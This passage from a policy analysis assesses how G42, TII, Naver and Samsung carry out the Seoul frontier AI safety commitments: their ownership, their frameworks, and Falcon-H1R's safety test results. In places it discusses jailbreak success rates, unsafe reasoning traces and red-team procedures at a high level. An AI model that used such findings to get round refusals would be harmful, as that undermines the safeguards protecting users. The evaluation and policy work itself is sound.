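The only documented reasons for the framework are those G42 gave. Its press release connects the framework to the Seoul commitments. According to MEA Tech Watch's *G42 Publishes Frontier AI Safety Framework to Guide Responsible AI Development*, Peng Xiao compared AI to electricity and added that "with such power comes responsibility". Companies usually give reasons like these, which do not rule out others, but any others would have to be inferred.

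Abu Dhabi may have told G42 to publish its framework, though no public order or policy shows that it did. Tahnoon had the authority, and the Emirates wanted to be seen as a responsible AI power. But the other Emirati signatory, the Technology Innovation Institute, is part of the state and had published no framework a year after the deadline. This makes such an order less likely, because a government that wanted its developers to keep the pledge could most easily have started with its own laboratory.

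The facts better fit the other possibility, that G42 wanted to reassure Microsoft and Washington. Microsoft's assurance agreement already covered responsible AI, and Smith sat on G42's board. In January 2025, three weeks before G42 published, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to the Emirates (the Trump administration withdrew it that May). The framework is also strongest on protecting model weights from theft, which is closely related to Washington's fears about China.

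None of this proves that the chips were the reason. The Seoul deadline explains the date just as well, since several American companies also published in the days before the Paris summit. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison cover the security of model weights, and most of those companies did not need an export licence to buy chips at home. Help from SaferAI and METR could explain much of the detail, whatever G42's reason for seeking that help.

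The two explanations also overlap. The Emirati government helped negotiate the assurance agreement, and it wants the Abu Dhabi campus as much as G42 does. The country's national security adviser, who chairs G42, has a strong reason to make the company acceptable to the Americans. State backing may well have mattered, but more because the state needs foreign technology than because it is concerned about severe risks. This seems the most likely account on the present evidence, though a single memo from G42 or Microsoft could disprove it.

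It is less clear that Washington ever cared about the framework. Freifeld reports that when the Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement in July 2026, it cited the Emirates' help against Iran and their trade and investment with the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* also presents chip access as a reward for that help. If G42 published its framework mainly to get chips, it now has less reason to maintain the framework, so its first transparency reports and audits after that decision will be better evidence of its motives than anything it wrote in 2025.

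## The Technology Innovation Institute: a government laboratory with no published framework

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi signed the Seoul commitments on the same day as G42 but, unlike G42, has not published a safety framework. In December 2025, METR listed it among the signatories without one, and nothing TII is known to have released with its models up to October 2026 serves as a framework.

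### A laboratory with one owner

TII is the government-funded applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. The council's secretary-general, Faisal Al Bannai, also advises the UAE president on strategic research and advanced technology, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). TII's *Falcon Terms and Conditions* lists the institute's legal form as "Sole Proprietorship L.L.C.", a company with a single owner. TII therefore has no outside shareholders who could ask for a framework, and the state that owns it would also write any law requiring one.

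State ownership makes TII's testing harder to check. If TII shared sensitive results only with its home government, as the pledge allows, one part of the state would be reporting to another.

### What TII has published

TII is best known for Falcon, a family of language models that it mostly releases with open weights. When TII signed the pledge, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said that developers must "keep trustworthiness and safety at the core of the technology's development", as The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024) reported. Her statement did not mention a framework. TII does not seem to have said publicly since then why it has not published one.

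The closest thing to a safety policy is a short set of rules for users. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3, from December 2024, prohibits four things:

- breaking the law;
- exploiting or harming minors or other living beings;
- spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others;
- defaming or harassing people.

The first two rules would cover someone who used Falcon to make a biological weapon, but the policy does not mention weapons or cyberattacks. The wording is also older than the pledge. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 2 has the same four rules, as does the September 2023 version for Falcon 180B. TII can update the policy for people who already use Falcon 2, because the licence refers to the latest version, but an update only helps with users who respect the licence.

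The table compares TII's public documents with the pledge.

| Paragraph | What the pledge asks for | What TII has published |
|---|---|---|
| I | Risk assessment before release, considering outside evaluations as appropriate | TII's own tests of whether a 2026 model gives harmful answers |
| II | Thresholds for intolerable risk | None |
| III | Measures to keep risk within the thresholds | Safety examples in training data, the four rules, and advice to users to add safeguards |
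| IV | A process for holding back or stopping a model | None |
| V and VI | Continued investment, clear roles and enough resources | No named person or committee responsible for severe risks |
| VII | Public reporting on the steps above | Detailed technical reports, but no account of how TII carries out the pledge |
| VIII | An explanation of how outsiders are involved, if at all | None |

The pledge covers general-purpose models, so the ones to examine are TII's language models. Some of its other recent models are too specialised for the pledge to matter much. *Falcon Perception* (2026) presents a model that finds and outlines objects in images, and a 300-million-parameter model that reads text in documents. The main model has 600 million parameters, according to TII's May announcement (TII, 2026). An August follow-up, *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), also concerns vision.

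### The safety tests for Falcon-H1R

TII released Falcon-H1R, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on 5 January 2026. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The paper *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent full technical account of a Falcon language model and includes a safety appendix.

The researchers gave the model 81,970 prompts from five collections. They used Llama Guard 3, an automatic classifier from Meta, to judge whether each output was safe. They scored the reasoning and the final answer separately and together. Where a collection has several parts, the table shows the lowest and highest scores.

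| Collection | Prompts | What it mainly tests | Safe answers | Safe reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 450 | Harmful requests and attempts to get round refusals | 90–98.7% | 80–96.7% |
| ALERT | 45,729 | Harmful requests, both plain and disguised | 97.7–98.2% | 90.9–92.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | Disguised harmful requests | 98.3% | 96.1% |
| WalledEval | 7,063 | Nine sets, including stereotypes and copyright | 96.2–100% | 82.2–100% |
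| SALAD-Bench | 26,518 | Harmful questions, some strengthened with attack methods | 97.9–99.5% | 93.3–97% |
| **Weighted average** | **81,970** | | **98.2%** | **92.6%** |

This is a lot of testing for a small model, and more than many developers publish. But the weakest result has little effect on the average, because more than half of the prompts come from ALERT and only 50 are ready-made jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's refusals). The classifier judged the answers to five of those 50 unsafe. An attacker would choose whatever method works, so this 10% failure rate is more informative than the 98.2% average.

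The classifier flagged the reasoning much more often than the answers. Chaabane and colleagues say this is not a safety failure, because the model has to reason about a harmful request to determine why it should refuse. That is plausible for many of the flagged texts, but a model could also write out something dangerous in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer, and the appendix does not report how often this happened. The researchers suggest that organisations may prefer to show users only the final answer, but because the weights are open, anyone who runs the model can also read its reasoning.

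Like the tests of G42's K2 Think, these do not show what the model can do once its refusals are gone, such as whether it could guide a novice through the steps of making a pathogen or break into a protected network. The appendix has no test of this kind and no threshold to compare a result with. Some of the collections include questions about weapons and hacking, but the appendix does not give separate scores for those subjects. It also does not mention any outside testers.

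OpenAI ran such a test before it released its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025. It trained the larger of the two to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks, and concluded that the model still did not reach OpenAI's threshold for high risk. TII compared Falcon-H1R with the smaller one, GPT-OSS-20B, but only on general abilities such as mathematics, coding and science.

TII has published even less about the safety of its larger Arabic models, which came out on the same day as Falcon-H1R. The biggest has 34 billion parameters and is meant for "high-stakes" work such as legal analysis and medical summaries. TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) contains no safety scores and only one paragraph on responsible AI. That paragraph warns of bias, invented facts and weaker performance on very long texts, and recommends that users run their own evaluations and add "appropriate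 guardrails".

The institute's newest text model is Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced it on 6 October 2026. Al Bayan reported that the model scored 84.83% on a test of that dialect, but reported no safety results.

### Why open weights make early testing more important

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, TII cannot recall the model, watch for misuse or improve the filters on their copies. Its tests before release therefore have to account for what a skilled user could do with the model later.

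TII made Falcon-H1R by giving an older Falcon model more training on worked solutions, mostly in mathematics, and then rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems. It scored 83.1% on AIME25, a set of difficult competition problems. Chaabane and colleagues then had it make many attempts at each problem in parallel, dropped the least confident ones and combined the rest, which raised the score to 96.7% without changing the weights. Someone with enough computing power could try the same approach on other tasks, so a test that allows only one attempt may underestimate what a released model can do.

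The main argument against worrying about Falcon is that its models add little to what is already available. Falcon-H1R competes with models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which anyone could already download. A person looking for help with a weapon would have no reason to pick Falcon if a stronger open model was just as easy to get. The argument is good and probably holds for every Falcon model so far.

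It has two limits, however. First, TII would need to compare its models with others in the fields that matter, such as biology and hacking, much as G42's shortcut does. Second, TII cannot assume that a better alternative exists for every use. Its strongest claim to be ahead of its rivals is in Arabic, where it reports that the 34-billion-parameter model beat Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on a general leaderboard, though that does not make the model dangerous.

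The other limit is that small models keep improving. METR notes that OpenAI rated its o1-preview model "medium" for biological risk in 2024 because it could help experts plan how to reproduce known threats. A small open model could eventually reach the same level and still be far behind the best models of its day. TII would need a fixed threshold to notice when that happened.

### Possible reasons for the silence

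Since TII has not explained itself, any account of its motives is conjecture, although some of the facts behind the possible reasons are documented.

**TII may think the pledge does not apply to its models.** They were behind the frontier when it signed. TII had released Falcon 2 11B twelve days earlier, and Epoch AI's *Falcon 2 11B* ranks the model 33rd of the 61 that the research group tracked at the time. On Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the model scores 110, while the best model now scores 167. But there is no record of TII giving this as its reason for not publishing a framework, and it signed the pledge knowing how its models compared. It could also have published one anyway, and METR offers an example for "pre-frontier" developers.

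The government may see no need for a public document because, as TII's owner, it can ask for information whenever it likes. Whether officials have ever discussed a framework with TII is unknown. Their public statements about Falcon mostly concern independence and language. In October 2026, Al Bannai said that having these capabilities in the Emirates gives the country real freedom to develop them and set its own priorities, Al Bayan reported.

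**Perhaps nobody outside the government is asking for a framework.** TII has a single owner and gives most of its models away, so it has no investors and few paying customers to reassure. G42 had to satisfy both Microsoft and the US government. This seems the most likely of the three reasons, because it would also explain why two developers with the same government behaved so differently. It is still conjecture, and TII is subject to some American influence too. It trained Falcon-H1R on 256 Nvidia H100 chips, a type that needed a US licence for export to the Emirates at the time. But TII may have rented the chips in another country, and G42 got permission to buy 35,000. Washington therefore had much less reason to ask TII for assurances.

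## Naver: an early framework, rewritten in 2026 around consumer services

Unlike TII, Naver published a safety framework within a month of signing the Seoul commitments, on 17 June 2024, almost eight months before the deadline. The company runs South Korea's most popular search engine as well as shopping, map and payment services, and develops the HyperCLOVA X family of language models. Its founder, Lee Hae-jin, spoke at the Seoul summit, which the South Korean government co-hosted (Asia Business Daily, *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*).

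On 7 July 2026, Naver published version 2.0 of its framework. The new version covers risks in consumer services and omits most of the material in the first version that addressed the Seoul commitments.

### A private company with friends in government

The South Korean state has several ties to Naver but does not control it. The National Pension Service, which invests South Koreans' public pension savings, was Naver's largest shareholder in 2025, with about 9%. The stake gives this public body little beyond a vote at shareholder meetings.

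Two former Naver executives joined the government in mid-2025. Han Seong-sook, Naver's chief executive until 2022, became minister for small businesses and start-ups. Ha Jung-woo, who had led Naver's Future AI Center, became the president's senior secretary for AI. The center opened in January 2024 with about 100 staff to work on AI technology and safety, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. The president's main adviser on AI therefore knew Naver's safety promises from his time at the company, but there is no public sign that he has asked Naver about them since.

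| Date | Naver and the state | Naver's safety work |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | | Future AI Center opens |
| May–June 2024 | South Korea co-hosts the summit | Naver signs the pledge and publishes its first framework |
| June–July 2025 | Two former executives join the government | |
| August 2025 | Science ministry picks Naver's cloud unit for the national model project | |
| January 2026 | Ministry drops the unit from the project; AI Basic Act takes effect | |
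| March 2026 | | AI Safety Center opens |
| July 2026 | | Version 2.0 of the framework |
| September 2026 | Ministry picks a group led by the unit to build a cybersecurity model | |

Naver's closest tie to the government was the national model project, South Korea's attempt to build "sovereign" AI models. The government launched it in June 2025 and initially chose five teams, whose models were to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Naver Cloud, the company's cloud and AI unit, led one team until January 2026, when the ministry dropped the team. Its model processed images with a component from Alibaba's Qwen, including the trained weights, and the ministry decided that the model did not count as an independent Korean one.

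The project has continued without a Naver team. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage led the three teams that remained in August 2026, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government also plans a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won (over $3 billion) from March 2027.

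The ministry dropped Naver from the project because its model used Alibaba's weights. Nothing public suggests that the ministry ever asked for the safety evaluations Naver had promised in its framework, although it could easily have made a test report another condition of the project.

In the first phase of the national project, Naver Cloud rented chips to the government for other teams to use. Direct computing support for Naver came only in September 2026, when the ministry promised its group up to 256 Nvidia B200 chips over ten months for the cybersecurity model (The Korea Herald, *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*, 2026). Naver is putting in 4,000 chips of its own, worth about 200 billion won (장, *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것"*, 2026). The state's share is at most about 6% of the chips. The offer came two months after version 2.0, so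 it cannot explain the rewrite.

### The 2024 framework: a schedule for loss of control

In its first framework, Naver (2024) separates two kinds of risk, "loss of control" and "misuse", and gives each its own procedure.

Loss of control means AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". To watch for it, Naver sorts AI into three levels and sets a different evaluation schedule for each:

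- **Hyperscale AI**, meaning very large systems, has no evaluation cycle.
- **Frontier AI**, meaning the most capable systems that exist now or will within a few years, gets an evaluation every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold.
- **Future AI** gets a schedule later, once its abilities are clearer.

Naver can use training computation as a measure of performance. If it evaluates a model in January and finishes a new one in February with seven times as much training computation, it should evaluate the new model straight away instead of waiting until April. Such a jump would be rare, since Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew four- or fivefold in a whole year. In practice, the three-month rule would trigger nearly all evaluations.

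Naver's three-month interval between evaluations is short, and many developers do not commit to evaluating so regularly. But Naver does not describe the tests, what result should cause alarm or how it would respond. Paragraph II of the pledge requires a threshold that outsiders can recognise, and Naver's scale does not include one.

### The misuse matrix

For misuse, Naver considers the purpose of a system and how much it needs safety guardrails. Its example of a "special" purpose is biochemical weaponisation.

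| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until additional safety measures are in place |
| **Special purpose** | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

The right-hand column is the strongest part of the framework and matches paragraph IV of the pledge fairly well. Naver commits to hold back a risky general model until it is safer, and not to release a risky special-purpose one at all. But Naver never defines a "high" need, so a manager who wanted to launch a product could rate the need as low, and outsiders would have no grounds to object. Naver also says the "do not deploy" case could arise "in theory".

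The Korean version of Naver's framework is milder than the English. Its example of a special purpose is developing biochemical substances, without the English version's mention of weapons. It also adds that loss-of-control risk does not rise steadily as systems improve. Naver's press release of 17 June 2024 likewise refers to biochemical materials. METR's summary repeats the weapons example from the English version, so foreign readers may have thought the framework focused more on severe risks than Korean readers did.

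The press release also suggests a commercial reason for publishing early. Naver planned to develop sovereign AI with governments and companies abroad, and presented the framework as part of that offer. A company that wants to sell national AI models to foreign governments has good reason to show that it takes safety seriously.

### Five elements of nine, and a score of 10%

The five METR elements in Naver's framework are deployment mitigations, a condition for halting deployment, a timetable for evaluations, accountability and a process for updates. The framework lacks capability thresholds, protection of model weights, a condition for halting development and a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in testing. It is the only one of the twelve frameworks that METR does not credit with protecting model weights.

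Stelling and colleagues gave Naver's framework 10% overall, ahead of only Cohere's. It scored 7% for risk identification, 7% for risk analysis, 8% for risk treatment and 18% for governance, and only the governance score comes near the median. Naver did have a chain of responsibility, in which the Future AI Center discussed risks, a working group decided which to raise with the board, and the board or its risk management committee made the final decision.

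These marks seem fair for a document of about nine pages, several of which cover research partnerships and future plans. They apply only to the 2024 version, because both groups finished their assessments before Naver rewrote it.

### Eight evaluations, none of them public

Naver had time for eight quarterly evaluations between the first framework and version 2.0. No result from any of them seems to be public.

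The schedule applied only to frontier AI, and in August 2024 Naver described HyperCLOVA X as "a frontier AI model". The phrase may have been marketing, since the model was well behind the best American ones, and Naver might reply that it had no frontier model. But because Naver used the label in public, it should either follow its own rule for frontier models or explain why the rule does not apply.

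Naver did some safety work before the framework, but that work cannot show that Naver applied the new rules. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes tests by Naver's researchers of the model's harmlessness in Korean and English. In April 2024 the company held a red-teaming event at which participants tried to provoke harmful output in seven areas, including cyberattacks. Ha told The Asia Business Daily in May 2024 that Naver had also set up a separate red team for research and development.

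Naver says it shares safety activities and outcomes in its *AI Safety Progress Report*. The quarterly evaluation results would fit naturally there, but whether any issue has covered them is unconfirmed. The company may have run all eight evaluations and kept sensitive details private, as the pledge allows. It could still publish the dates, the model names and a sentence on the outcome without helping anyone misuse the models.

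### What version 2.0 took out and put in

Naver (2026) organises the new framework around three protected groups (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") and three protected values (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). Pairing each group with each value gives nine categories of risk.

| Subject | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
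| Main object | AI systems, especially frontier models | AI services, including those that combine several models |
| Loss of control | A category of its own | Not mentioned |
| Misuse | A category of its own, with biochemical weapons as the example | Part of the general service risks, with no weapons example |
| Time of evaluation | Every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch, with no fixed interval |
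| Strongest response | Do not deploy | Impact assessment before launch, then continued safety evaluations |
| Dedicated safety body | Future AI Center, a forum for different teams | AI Safety Center, founded in March 2026 |
| Final decision | Board or its risk management committee | Board and its risk management committee |
| Information for users | Guides and feedback | Notices about generative AI, explanations and feedback channels |

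Naver gives no example of a risk in any of the nine categories. "Life and physical safety" would cover both an epidemic that someone started with a model's help and an injury from a faulty heater that a shopping assistant recommended. The Seoul commitments are about the first kind of risk, but the new framework has no separate procedure for it.

The clearest improvement is in staffing. Naver now has full-time staff who work only on AI safety, and it promises to maintain their independence. They work in the AI Safety Center, which is part of the chief corporate responsibility officer's organisation. Naver now has three layers of oversight. The teams that run services have a new, explicit duty to apply the framework, the centre and a risk working group support and manage those teams, and the board has the final decision, as it did in 2024.

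Naver also promises to consult independent experts on safety evaluations and important decisions, which relates to paragraph VIII of the pledge. In one reported use of the new process, Naver reviewed AI Tab, a search feature it launched in June 2026, at every stage from design to release, according to Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*. Lee's report includes no test results.

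By METR's definitions, version 2.0 would probably lose credit for the element on halting deployment and perhaps for the one on its evaluation timetable, leaving it with three or four of the nine elements. It has begun to resemble the general governance documents that METR lists separately from the frameworks.

Naver may regard the old rules as still in force for its models. Its website still carries the 2024 framework, and the current file names the AI Safety Center as its manager. The centre did not exist until March 2026, so someone has edited the file since then. The rules match the text Naver posted in August 2024. But in version 2.0 Naver calls the earlier framework "Beta", a label the 2024 texts do not use, and does not say that any part of it still applies. If Naver confirmed that the old matrix and schedule remain in force, most of the objections to the new version would no longer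 apply.

### The same model under both versions

Suppose Naver built a model to help pharmaceutical companies design molecules, and tests showed that it could also design nerve agents and that a determined user could get around its filters.

Under the 2024 framework, the model's purpose counts as special, because Naver gives biochemical development as its example of a special purpose. The need for guardrails is high, because the filters fail. The result is "do not deploy", even for authorised users. If Naver later found safeguards that worked and rated the need as low, it could open the model to authorised users only.

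Under version 2.0, Naver would first record a risk to people's lives and physical safety, then look up the service in the new matrix.

| Type of service | Risk level | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High | Impact assessment before launch, continued evaluations afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable | Suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, broad use or high impact | Notable | Suitable safety measures in advance |
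| General domain, narrow use and low impact | Low | Suitable safety measures, then improvements after launch |

Naver now treats a domain as special if a service in it uses "high-impact AI" as defined in the AI Basic Act. The Act covers medical care and medical devices but does not name drug research, so the model could well count as a general service with a high impact. Naver would then take safety measures suited to the service and launch it. If Naver classified the model as special, it would have to assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating the service afterwards, but no cell in the matrix requires it to withhold the model.

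Naver might still withhold a service in practice. The framework includes a check on whether each service meets the company's safety standards, and the board could stop a launch. But Naver does not publish those standards or commit to withholding a service that fails them. An outsider could have shown that a release broke the 2024 matrix, at least where Naver had admitted that the need for guardrails was high, but version 2.0 contains no comparable rule.

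### What the AI Basic Act requires

The AI Basic Act, South Korea's framework law on AI, passed the National Assembly in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026, less than six months before version 2.0. Three sets of its duties are relevant here.

**High-impact AI** covers systems that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas such as energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loans and school assessment. A company that offers such a system must have a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users, ensure human supervision and keep records of its safety measures. Under the Act, it should also try to assess the effect on basic rights beforehand, but this is not a strict requirement.

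The part of the Act closest to the Seoul commitments is a separate article on very large models. It applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations that also meet the implementing decree's conditions on how advanced and how risky a system is. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

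Companies must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, label the AI's output, and give clear notice when artificial sound, images or video could pass for real.

Naver's known models are probably far below the threshold for very large models. In December 2025 it released one with 32 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is six calculations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. If Naver used 15 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, the total would be:

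6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴

That is about one thirty-fifth of the threshold. With the same amount of data, a model would need more than a trillion parameters to reach it.

The penalties are also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fines alone would not deter a company of Naver's size, but the law can still influence a company that wants public contracts and has former colleagues in the cabinet.

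### Did the law prompt the change?

Naver lists the Act as one of three changes that version 2.0 responds to. The timing fits this explanation, and the text supports it for much of what Naver added. Naver took the definition of the special domain directly from the Act. The impact assessment before launch resembles the one the Act encourages, and the promised notices to users closely follow the rules on generative AI.

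The Act did not require Naver to remove its test for loss of control or its promise to withhold dangerous models. In fact, it requires developers of very large models to manage risk throughout a model's life. Naver could have kept its old procedures for models and added the new ones for services.

The law may still have had an indirect effect. It gave Naver binding duties for its services but, because of the high threshold, probably none for severe risks from its models. Compliance teams with limited time usually start with what the law requires. If that happened here, the AI safety law helped displace a voluntary promise on more serious risks. This is a guess about motives, and internal drafts of version 2.0 could easily disprove it.

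Naver's other two reasons deserve to be taken seriously. One is its "On-Service AI" strategy of building AI into search, shopping and other existing products. Naver has acted on this strategy by closing Clova X, its separate chatbot, and moving the functions into search, while AI Tab has passed 10 million monthly users (Lee, 2026, *Naver winds down services to bolster AI, commerce businesses*). The same model can be harmless when it summarises restaurant reviews and risky when it answers medical questions, so reviewing each service makes sense.

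The remaining reason is that one service may now use several models, some of them from other companies. A framework that covered only Naver's own models would miss faults in other companies' models and faults that appear only when two models work together. This was a practical concern, since Naver had lost its place in the national project over an Alibaba component.

Both are good arguments for examining services as well as models, but not for examining services instead of models. If a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, it can probably do so in any service that lets people ask open questions. It is easier to find this out once, by examining the model, than to rely on every service team to notice.

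Naver could have made a better argument, that its own models are too weak to pose severe risks and that the makers of the stronger models it rents are responsible for testing them. This may be true, but Naver did not argue it in version 2.0. At the launch, the company's AI safety policy leader, Song Dae-seop, explained the move from models to services. In the remarks Lee reported, he did not explain why version 2.0 drops loss of control, the three-month schedule and the refusal to deploy.

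This matters for the last step of follow-through, which is not weakening a framework without explanation. Naver announced the new version openly and explained its general direction, which is more than some companies have done, but it gave no reasons for the changes to the parts most central to the pledge. Overall, Naver met the deadline easily, covered severe risks in outline, published no evidence of the promised evaluations and then weakened its framework with only a partial explanation.

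### The cybersecurity model

Naver's next large project will test the new framework in a field where severe risks are more likely. The model it is building for the science ministry should help defend South Korean networks, but a model that is good at finding weaknesses to repair can often find them for attackers too.

Under the 2024 matrix, Naver could have treated cybersecurity as a special purpose and limited the model to authorised users, or withheld it if the safeguards failed. Under version 2.0, the model's treatment depends largely on who uses it. Cybersecurity is not itself one of the Act's listed areas, but a model used to protect a power grid or a hospital might fall within one.

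The Act exempts AI used only for national defence or security, so military work could fall outside it. Chiang (2026) reports in *Naver speeds up defense AI push, flags data and procurement hurdles* that Naver has set up a defence team and sent engineers to adapt its systems for the armed forces. Because Naver now uses the Act to define its special domains, its most sensitive customers could end up in the general category unless the company makes an exception.

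The ministry could close these gaps by using its contract to require Naver to measure the model's offensive abilities, set a limit in advance and give the results to the country's AI Safety Institute. The contract's terms are not public. The ministry's reported reasons for choosing Naver's group were its broad partnership of 32 companies and institutions, its technology and its development strategy, with no mention of the Seoul commitments.

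## Samsung: a device-safety document offered for a frontier pledge

Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of phones, televisions and memory chips, has published a five-page document called an AI Safety Framework. It covers AI that runs on consumer devices and sets no threshold for severe risks. Samsung presents it as fulfilling a different, much less demanding pledge from the same Seoul summit.

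### How far Samsung is state-backed

The South Korean state does not control Samsung. Two other companies in the Samsung group, Samsung Life Insurance and Samsung C&T, together hold about 12% of the shares, and the founding Lee family leads the group. The National Pension Fund holds 6.99%, according to Investing.com's page *Samsung Electronics Co Ltd (005930)*.

The National Pension Service manages the fund for the health and welfare minister and aims to maximise returns. Its Samsung shares were worth about 114 trillion won in 2026, roughly 7% of the fund, so the state has a large financial interest in the company's success. In 2015 the health minister pressed the fund to vote for a merger between two Samsung companies, and a court later sent him to prison for it. He used the fund to help Samsung, however, rather than to make demands of it.

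Support for chip making is Samsung's more substantial tie to the state. South Korea gives chip makers tax credits for new factories and equipment, and in February 2025 the National Assembly raised the rate for large companies from 15% to 20%. The credit depends on investment and is unrelated to AI safety. In December 2024, the United States also awarded Samsung up to $4.7 billion for its factories in Texas.

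Samsung does not need public money to build AI models. It spent 37.7 trillion won on research and development in 2025, according to its *Letter to Shareholders*, about eight times the budget of the frontier programme that the government plans to start in 2027. It led none of the teams in the national model project. The government still has some influence over the company, since the same letter cites a government campaign for cash dividends in explaining its payouts. Samsung is therefore "state-backed" only in the loose sense that the state subsidises its main business and its profits help pay for pensions.

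### Which models it builds and which it buys in

Gauss is Samsung's family of general-purpose models. Samsung (2024) introduced the second generation, Gauss2, in three sizes that all handle text, code and images. It presented only the smallest, Compact, as a model for devices. It said the larger two, Balanced and Supreme, matched or beat leading open-source models at coding and answering in several languages. It did not name the open-source models or give any parameter counts.

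| Gauss models | When they became known | Known or likely use |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss2 Compact | November 2024 | Phones and other devices |
| Gauss2 Balanced and Supreme | November 2024 | Larger models; Samsung used the Gauss2 family for in-house coding |
| Gauss 2.3, 2.3 Think and O Flash | November 2025 | An in-house tool for building AI agents |
| Gauss 4 E2B and Gauss 3.8 3B | November 2026, from test code | Probably phones |
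| GaussA 26B and 30B | November 2026, from test code | Unknown |

The source for the 2025 models is Shaik's *Samsung develops its own Agentic AI tools and improves Gauss AI models* (2025). TecStudio's *One UI 9.5 revela pistas de um modelo Gauss 4* (2026) reports that the website SammyGuru found the newest names in test versions of Samsung's phone software. Samsung has not announced these models. If the names follow the usual conventions, Gauss 4 E2B has about 2 billion effective parameters and the largest GaussA model has 30 billion. Google uses the label E2B for one of its small open models, so Samsung may have adapted that model instead of training its own, but the name alone does not prove it.

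Samsung relies on other companies for stronger models. Its phones use Google's Gemini for many of the Galaxy AI features, and Samsung expects to have Galaxy AI on 800 million devices by the end of 2026 (Farooqui, 2026, *Galaxy AI will be available on 800 million devices*). The test software also let engineers choose Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to run a phone agent. Samsung's partnership with OpenAI includes enterprise software as well as chips and memory (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI*).

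### What the five pages contain

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* has two main processes. The first, data and model governance, is mostly record-keeping. Before acquiring data, staff plan what they need and assess the data's quality and risks. They monitor the acquisition, verify the data, and register it with a "data card" to track it later. Each model gets a similar card, a checklist of safety principles, and an assessment of its fairness, transparency and accountability.

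The other process is safety evaluation. Samsung runs public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability, and its red team attacks the model. The work has four phases:

1. **Planning.** Evaluators and developers decide which threats to consider, and set the goals, scope and resources for the tests.
2. **Analysis and design.** They assess the model's risks, choose benchmarks and comparison models, and design hostile tests.
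3. **Evaluation and testing.** The red team runs manual and automated attacks in an environment separate from the live product. Developers receive interim reports and can respond to them.
4. **Operation and maintenance.** After the final report, developers choose a remedy, such as retraining the model or switching to a safer one, and the evaluators test again.

This is a sensible procedure for consumer software. The second test matters most, because it checks whether the remedy worked.

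Samsung also has a clear chain of responsibility. Its AI Strategy Team manages the safety processes, and a governance council brings that team together with the research and compliance departments. The council takes important issues to a committee under the chief executive, according to Samsung's *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*. This structure meets much of paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments, which covers roles and internal accountability.

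### The missing threshold

The framework does not mention biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Its benchmarks would also be poor at detecting these risks. If a new Gauss model gave a novice accurate, polite instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, the answer would be neither toxic in tone nor biased, and its accuracy could even improve the model's score on a test of truthfulness.

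Samsung's red team might still find the problem if it had planned to look for it. The developers would then retrain the model and the evaluators would test it again. But the framework has no rule for what happens if the model still gives the instructions. Samsung does not commit to withholding a model that keeps failing or to stopping its development. A product manager could accept the remaining risk without breaking any published rule.

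On its ethics page, Samsung gives a slightly broader list of the risks it tests for, including misuse of a model's output and "dangerous information". The second phrase could cover weapons, but Samsung does not define the term or publish test results for it.

Outside counts differ on whether Samsung's document meets the pledge. METR and Stelling and colleagues treat Samsung as neither a publisher nor a defaulter, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight defaulters and appears to include Samsung among them. The stricter count is closer to the text of the pledge, which asks for a framework "focused on severe risks", because Samsung's safety document does not have that focus.

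### The other Seoul pledge

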